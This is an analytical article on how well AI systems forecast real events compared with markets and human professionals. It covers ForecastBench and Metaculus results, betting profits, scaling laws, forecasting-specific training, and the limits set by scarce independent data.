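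Dominus then tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market, using more than 400,000 forecasts. With so many tests, some entries will look better than the market by luck. About 90 of the 527 had results compatible with no difference from the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, chance would make about two of them look significantly better, and two did. Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

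The scores compare each entry with the market price on the day its forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt, although Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier one. Some entries may therefore have improved on the price in the prompt without passing the test.

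Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The system was ahead of the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the median by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to judge these two without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi AI, which the institute singled out because its system had already done well on many of the same questions.

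Even an excellent forecaster has little room to improve on these prices, because traders considered many of the outcomes nearly certain. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench sets the level of the index by the average difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer ones were harder. Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 in August, one point above the superforecasters' score on the same day, even though it was below their April score.

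### Metaculus's contests with professionals

Metaculus has compared bots and people more directly, by giving them the same questions at the same time. It pays ten professional forecasters with strong records and hides their answers from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The questions resolve within a few months. Typical ones from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

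Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, or an average for numerical questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}.$$

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%.

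| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) |

As late as the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found no clear trend in the bots' favour. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap between professional forecasters and bots had nearly closed by spring 2026. The series has no score between those dates, so it can't show whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. In July 2026, before Metaculus published this result, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead over bots.

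*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows the professionals still slightly ahead in summer 2026, but chance could easily explain the small gap. The result could also be consistent with a real lead of five points for either side. The change since spring was not statistically significant either (p = 0.784).

Individual rankings favour the professionals more than team comparisons do. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A small team of good bots does better than its members do individually because combining their forecasts cancels some of their errors, but a team of all 274 bots that entered in summer scored −12.08.

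The spring results also suggest that people and bots may have different strengths. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Metaculus warns against relying on this breakdown, which includes only nine multiple-choice questions.

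### The Metaculus Cup and profits from betting

On September 5, 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a four-month contest that anybody can enter, and hundreds did. Bots also came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

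The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with professionals. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and when many bots enter, one may win by luck. The scoring also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, so it helps to answer early and keep every forecast up to date. A program can do that every day, while most people don't have the time. This is useful to a client who wants current forecasts on hundreds of questions, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

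Developers also cite their trading profits. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch had gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio since June. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

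These cases reached the press because they were successes, and developers who lost money have no reason to advertise it. Someone without any skill who makes only fair bets has at most a 35 in 1.94 million chance, or about 1 in 55,000, of turning $35 into $1.94 million. But millions of Americans use prediction markets, and if a million of them had bet that boldly without skill, up to 18 would be expected to succeed by luck. Most users don't stake everything again and again, and they pay fees, so luck is a less likely explanation than this estimate suggests. A record of every bet by every developer would be much better evidence of skill than the total won by one of them.

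If AI forecasters are good enough to make money, their trades will make market prices more accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about share prices then applies to prediction markets, so the profits should shrink as more people use such systems. ForecastBench measures forecasters by their lead over the market, so an AI system could become more accurate without raising its score if the other traders improved as much.

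### Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error, and that good human forecasters are already close to it.

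A tie with the best people would be expected if bots had reached a limit, but also if they were still improving and about to overtake people. Two contests with scores near zero are not enough to tell which is happening. Given the margins of error in the spring and summer contests, detecting a steady lead of two points for either side would take roughly three to ten more contests of this size.

The contests also differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in their questions and participants. Some questions were about Tesla's deliveries or the price of oil rather than geopolitics, and no result reported separately for geopolitical questions shows who is ahead on them. The superforecasters on ForecastBench mostly worked alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of teams with tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

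If language models improved at other tasks for several more years but still only matched human forecasters, that would support that reasoning much better than one tie does. If AI consistently beat well-equipped human teams on political questions, that would count strongly against it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may provide some of the evidence. It records probabilities from political experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies for the same events, and anyone can score them once the outcomes are known.

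Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that they are now close, though Cup results don't prove equality. He works with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer. He had thought that forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, which people get from living. He now thinks that people often use this feel as a shortcut because a full analysis would take too long. By contrast, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels.

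Cheap searches like these weaken Hayek's and Sunstein's case further, though not the part about facts that nobody has written down.

### Forecasts over several years

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those with known outcomes have the shortest horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

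Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a somewhat longer test. The contest opens in early 2027, welcomes AI agents, and asks about events up to the end of that year. It will have only about 35 questions, which is too few to detect a small difference in skill.

Researchers could get results faster by asking a language model to forecast recent decades that it knew nothing about. But developers would have to remove every trace of those decades from its training text, and it would have much less to learn from than current models do.

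### Conditional and causal questions

Governments often want to know what will happen if they do something. An example of a conditional question is how likely a recession is if the opposition wins the next election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted in 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

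Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a voter or minister whether one event would cause another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy will be weak before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is not. A recession follows 60% of the time after a weak economy and 10% of the time otherwise, whoever wins. The correct forecasts are then a 43% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 22.5% if it loses. These forecasts differ because a weak economy makes both an opposition victory and a recession more likely, even though the election result has no effect on the chance of recession.

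A forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing the two election results separately for a weak economy and a strong one. The chance of recession is 60% if the economy is weak and 10% if it is strong, whichever party wins. Real elections involve many such factors, and just ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so fairly cheaply. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, such as a plan known only to party leaders.

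Testing causal forecasts is harder still, because nobody can see what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, much as Music Lab released the same songs in separate worlds. They can then check whether an AI system correctly forecast the effect of that decision. Failure would be evidence that the system can't forecast the effects of real governments' decisions, but success would not guarantee that it can, because the game has fixed rules.

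### Events without precedent

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has argued that people will keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines rely on past data. But human forecasters also learn from the past and usually start from a base rate. Neither people nor machines can rely on base rates when nothing comparable has happened before.

Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. The blog suggests that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little may work badly for AI. The misses may also be less independent than they look. Better models improve at many tasks at once, so underestimating the general pace would lead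 to wrong forecasts about all of them.

We can't tell from good scores on ordinary questions how well anyone forecasts rare shocks. Suppose certain shocks each have a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster gives them 1% while another gives them 2%. The second expects twice as many shocks, but their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, and it would take about 1,600 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. In Metaculus's spring contest, the professionals and the bots had only 99 questions in common.

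## Does more scale keep reducing the error?

By 2026, language models were roughly as accurate as professional forecasters, and AI companies were still building larger models. Whether larger models will become more accurate than professionals depends on how much of the remaining error comes from models being too small. Researchers have studied this closely for text prediction, where error falls in a regular way as models grow. There is much less evidence for forecasts of real events.

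### The scaling law for text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Its loss, $L$, is the average log loss of those predictions. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this loss, which researchers often call the Chinchilla law after a model in the study:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

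$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the error from the model being too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the error from having seen too little text to learn them. $E$ is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can be certain of the next word. Together, the other two terms measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

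Suppose $E$ is 0.60, the data term stays at 0.02, and the parameter term is 0.08 for a model with a billion parameters. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the parameter term.

| Parameters | Parameter term | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.70 | |
| 10 billion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 100 billion | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
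| 1 trillion | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 10 trillion | 0.005 | 0.625 | 0.005 |

The last step adds 1,000 times as many parameters as the first but reduces the loss by an eighth as much. Without more data, adding parameters could not bring the loss below 0.62, and even unlimited data could not bring it below 0.60.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses assumptions about how the tokens in a text depend on each other to derive a stricter formula, in which only the larger of the two reducible terms counts. The model in the table would then stop improving at 100 billion parameters, when its parameter term has fallen to the size of its data term. The additive formula is a special case that applies when developers increase parameters and data in balance.

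Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that returns to scale are already hopelessly low for scientific work. They use a law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which the exponent for computation is 0.05. Halving the loss would then take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation. But the 2020 law has no separate term for the floor, so this figure is for halving the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the floor its own term and estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34, so about eight times as many parameters would halve the parameter term.

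### Why the law does not carry over to forecasts

Text loss is an average over every kind of text. A model can lower it by learning grammar, computer code or the results of old football matches without getting better at predicting elections. We also can't infer the lowest achievable error in predicting elections from the lowest achievable loss on text.

Even when accuracy on a task improves as a model's text loss falls, it may improve unevenly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a task on which accuracy stays near its minimum at first as the loss falls, then rises steeply. A small mistake in predicting a larger model's loss can therefore become a large mistake in predicting its accuracy. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*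 (2025) reports average errors below three percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to make the predictions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that predictions were useful only up to about a hundred times as much computation. All three papers concern benchmarks with known answers, not future events.

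*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) provides the closest thing to a scaling law for social prediction. Ziems, Held and colleagues tested 85 models trained on the same collection of web text, with up to 100 times as much computation for the largest as for the smallest. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and answers to Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986. On the last task, the models predicted a person's answer in 2019 from their earlier answers. Loss fell steadily on all three tasks as computation increased.

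Ziems and colleagues then used 35 other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to work out what the lower loss meant for accuracy. On Americans' Changing Lives, the best model was right 65% of the time. They estimated that gaining another five points would take over 1,000 times as much computation, and that accuracy would never exceed 77%.

The 77% limit is doubtful. It is roughly the accuracy that the straight-line fit gives at zero loss, but a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100% and so would always be right. The line must therefore bend somewhere, and the estimate of 1,000 times could also be far off. The result still shows that accuracy can rise very slowly while loss falls smoothly. The models had no access to search and were trained only to predict text, so the result doesn't show what a modern forecasting system could do.

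The gains also varied between populations. Models' scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted Canadian opinions, but only 6% for Pakistani opinions. The relationship tended to be weakest for places that the training text rarely mentioned.

### Four kinds of scale

Scaling a forecaster can mean giving it more parameters, more historical data, more current information or more computation for each forecast, and these reduce different errors.

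More parameters let a model represent more complicated relationships, but they help only if the training data contain enough cases to learn those relationships. With too few cases, a larger model has more ways to fit noise, which is why researchers predicting market returns had to shrink their largest models' coefficients heavily.

More historical data help a model estimate those relationships more precisely, as long as people still behave as they did in the past.

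Current information, such as a new poll, can lower the minimum possible error. Majumdar proves that a model's output cannot contain more information about the right answer than its input does, whatever the model's size. Searching for documents raises that limit by adding to the input. But some of the facts relevant to a forecast do not exist yet, so no search can find them.

With more computation per forecast, a model can draw more inferences from the facts it has. For example, it can run a simulation many times, or average several separate forecasts to reduce random errors. When a system spends the extra computation on searching, much of the benefit may come from the information it finds. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggested this, since the models that read more pages improved more.

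A new commercial language model usually changes several of these at once, so its improvement over the previous model doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate that the best language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench, after adjusting for question difficulty. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored a better 0.101. The yearly improvement was 0.020 on questions about data series. On market questions, it was 0.015 when models could see the market price, which some of them copied, and 0.036 when they could not.

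Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, are much more pessimistic. They gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions resolved from June 30, 2025 onward, the four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), against 0.216 for the base rate. Neither newer nor more expensive versions were significantly better. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.210, and one with 7 billion scored 0.234. Li and colleagues conclude that more capacity helps only weak models.

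| | Bastani and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Half from data series, half from forecasting sites | Polymarket questions, including sport, weather and cryptocurrency |
| Information given | Current value of each data series; market prices in one version | The question alone |
| Models compared | The best available over about two years | Four Claude models released within about six months, and two Qwen models from 2024 |
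| Score | Adjusted for difficulty | Not adjusted |

The scores themselves can't be compared, because the questions differ in difficulty.

The lack of current information probably matters most. A model without today's bitcoin price can't predict well whether bitcoin will be above $100,000 on Friday, however many parameters it has. If many of the Polymarket questions are like this, good models will get similar scores because they all lack the same facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that letting the models search might change their result.

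The Claude models were also released close together. A trend of 0.016 a year implies an improvement of only 0.008 over six months, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.01 on each model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009, which is evidence against steady progress but compatible with improvement over several years.

The study can't measure the effect of size among the Claude models, because Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts. Its only direct comparison of size is between the two Qwen models, and the larger one was clearly better. The test period also began before the listed training cutoffs of three of the Claude models, so their training data may include some of the outcomes.

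"Barely better than the base rate" may also be too harsh. The Claude models' scores amount to a skill of 11% to 15%, which would be poor if the questions were easy and excellent if they were close to coin tosses. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, a comparison that would have helped show how hard the questions were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's trend is measured by release date, not model size, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. It also can't continue in a straight line, because an improvement of 0.016 a year from GPT-4.5's score would reach zero in a little over six years, which would mean predicting every outcome with certainty.

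### Four models and a bookmaker

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared forecasts from four leading models with probabilities from betting odds. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all with web access, estimated the chances of a win, draw or loss at the same time, about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches.

The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a one-third probability would score 0.667. The betting market scored 0.469, the best model 0.471 and the worst 0.483. On log loss, Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806) did slightly better than the market (0.807). Gaps this small over 104 matches don't show which forecaster is better.

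The models' probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Where the two differed, the models' probabilities don't seem to have reflected information missing from the market's. Three of the four lost money on their imaginary bets against the market's favourite, and the fourth made only five such bets.

The models came from different companies, which do not disclose model sizes, so this was not a test of parameter count. But the results suggest that making a model larger may help little when it already has access to a good market price. It may help more on questions that no bookmaker covers.

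### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train an existing model on forecasting questions. Prediction markets supply too few questions for this, and a model can often answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025.

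A model with 8 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning to give an answer and the probability that it was correct, with rewards based on what had actually happened. Rewarding only accuracy made its probabilities less reliable, while using only a version of the Brier score discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions. Combining the two rewards worked best.

On questions from May to August 2025, after the training period, the small model was competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration. News articles helped a great deal, even though Chandak and colleagues supplied none from the last month before each outcome. Some training questions contained hints that gave away the answer, and training on these made the model worse at forecasting. After the hints were removed, further filtering achieved the same accuracy with about a third as much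 data and computation.

Other studies have found gains in larger models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with five scoring rules as rewards, and most versions beat the original. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used earlier ForecastBench questions for training and reduced the Brier score on later ones from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply making the original forecasts consistent with one another, for example by adjusting the chances of rival outcomes to add up to 100%, reduced the score by about 3%.

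These gains came without more parameters, so at least some of the models' earlier error was reducible, but they don't show how long such gains will last. Thousands of news questions may concern the same few elections and wars, so a set of 52,183 questions contains far fewer independent events.

### When more capable models do worse

Better models can make worse forecasts when something grows explosively and then stops. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They showed language models the rising numbers without saying what they represented, and asked the models to forecast a range of possible values up to 210 steps ahead. They scored the ranges with the extension of the Brier score used in the VIEWS conflict competition.

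Across 27 models, the more capable ones tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general ability and accuracy. The correlation was +0.61 for series that grew linearly before falling, so more capable models tended to do better on those. The capable models detected exponential growth and extrapolated it, which made the upper end of their ranges far too high once the growth stopped.

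The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza. The measles test is the most convincing, because it covered 1,339 epidemic seasons in American states without selecting those that ended in a crash. For Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and the middle forecast was about seven million times too high.

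To isolate the effect of size, Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The larger version did worse on the simulated epidemics, and so did versions with extra training to follow instructions. More computation per forecast did not solve the problem either. In a related test based on the game Freeciv, the correlation was −0.42 across all models and −0.56 among those that reasoned before answering. The two figures cover different groups of models, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that reasoning made the forecasts worse.

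When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of each Covid-19 series, more capable models became more accurate than less capable ones. But naming the country did not help with hyperinflation series, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked directly.

This failure may not show up in scores on yes-or-no questions. In the Freeciv test, more capable models did better on the ordinary Brier score even as the ranges they forecast got worse. The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question by at most one point, however far the true number is from the forecast, while the penalty on a range keeps growing with the distance. Tests with only yes-or-no questions, such as ForecastBench, could therefore show steady progress while forecasts of extreme growth get worse.

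### Bigger models of time series

The statistician Spyros Makridakis has run forecasting competitions since 1982, when simple methods did about as well as complicated ones. The fourth, M4, covered 100,000 time series in 2018. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than an average of three simple methods. The winner was about 10% more accurate than that average. It combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old technique that gives recent values more weight.

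M5, held in 2020, used 42,840 series of Walmart sales. Machine learning clearly won this time, with the best entry about 22% more accurate than the best simple method. The series were closely related, so a model could learn from one product how a promotion or holiday might affect another. But only about 7.5% of the teams beat the best simple method.

Developers have since trained general time-series models on much larger collections. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes five models from the software company Datadog, with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On a benchmark that includes energy, retail, weather and finance, the models' average rank against competitors improved with size, from 26.8 for 22 million parameters to 21.4 for 313 million and 20.3 for 2.5 billion. On another benchmark, the model with 313 million parameters beat the one with a billion on some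 measures. Datadog also trained the three largest models on about 50% more data than the two smallest, so size was not the only difference. Khwaja and colleagues say that larger versions of rival models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, and that classical methods still extrapolate simple patterns better.

*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to 21 such models on 23 forecasting tasks. It found that size helps more when a model is given a longer history. According to its formula, with 4,096 past observations, ten times as many parameters reduce the error by about 3.5%, and 625 times as many by about 9%. In a separate experiment with shorter histories, further training one of the models on the series it had to forecast reduced its error by about 15%.

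Their formula also implies that a model with 100 million parameters stops benefiting from a longer history after about 4,200 observations. A website's traffic can supply that many within days, but a monthly economic series would take 350 years to reach that length. Dai and colleagues tested only series with more than 1,000 past observations, which would take 83 years to collect monthly, so their results are weak evidence about most economic series.

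More training data doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. *Olivia* (2026), which presents a small model with 5.1 million parameters, reports that error fell at first as the training set grew. It concludes that further gains depend on the model's capacity and on whether the added series behave similarly.

### Too few independent histories

Forecasters of economies and markets can't collect more history by buying computers. How much they need depends on the strength of the pattern they are looking for. In a regression with one predictor, $T$ observations and a small R², the t-statistic is about

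$$t \approx \sqrt{T \cdot R^2}.$$

To detect a monthly R² of 0.5% at two standard errors, a researcher therefore needs about $4/0.005 = 800$ months of data, or 67 years. Even then, the t-statistic would fall below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 130 years. For an R² of 0.1%, even a 50% chance requires about 333 years. These figures hold only if the researcher chose the predictor in advance and its effect never changed.

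Replacing monthly data with daily data gives about 21 times as many observations. But if the predictor changes slowly, like the dividend-price ratio, its daily R² is about 21 times smaller than its monthly R², so the t-statistic hardly changes.

Pooling countries or firms can help, but shared shocks limit the gain, just as shared news did in the referendum example. By the same formula, $n$ countries with equally variable errors and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair are only as informative as

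$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent countries. With 38 countries and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding more countries could never raise it above 3.3.

Pooling data across cases works best when the shocks to each case are mostly separate and the relationship is the same everywhere. It also works well for predicting differences between cases. For example, a researcher predicting which firms will do better than others can subtract the market's average return each month, which removes the shock they all share and leaves thousands of partly independent comparisons. Predicting the market itself is harder, because 5,000 firms that went through the 2008 crash together provide only one example of a crash.

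Pooling data from different countries can make forecasts worse if the relationship being learned differs between them. A rise in interest rates quickly hurts homeowners in countries where most mortgages have variable rates, but has little immediate effect where most are fixed. A model trained on both kinds of country will learn an average response that is wrong for each, unless its data also include the type of mortgage people have.

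Larger collections of text have a similar limit. Training a language model on thousands of books about the crash of 1929 may give it more information about the causes, but the books all describe the same event, so they don't add another example of a crash.

### Agreement among models

When many models make similar forecasts, they may have found everything that anyone could predict, or they may share the same mistakes. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and when forecasting the World Cup they could read the same news and betting odds. The four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. ChatGPT's choice was wrong in 33 matches and the four disagreed in eight, so all four were wrong together in at least 25.

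This does not prove that they reasoned badly. Four perfect forecasters with the same information would agree completely and still miss every upset. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on newer ones, but this too could be due to either shared weaknesses in the models or events that nobody could have foreseen.

A more useful test is to change something the models share. Researchers can train one model on forecasting questions, or give it information that the others lack, and see whether its error falls. Before a football match, for example, they might ask the team's doctor about injuries and tell the model about one that isn't known to the bookmaker or included in the other models' data.
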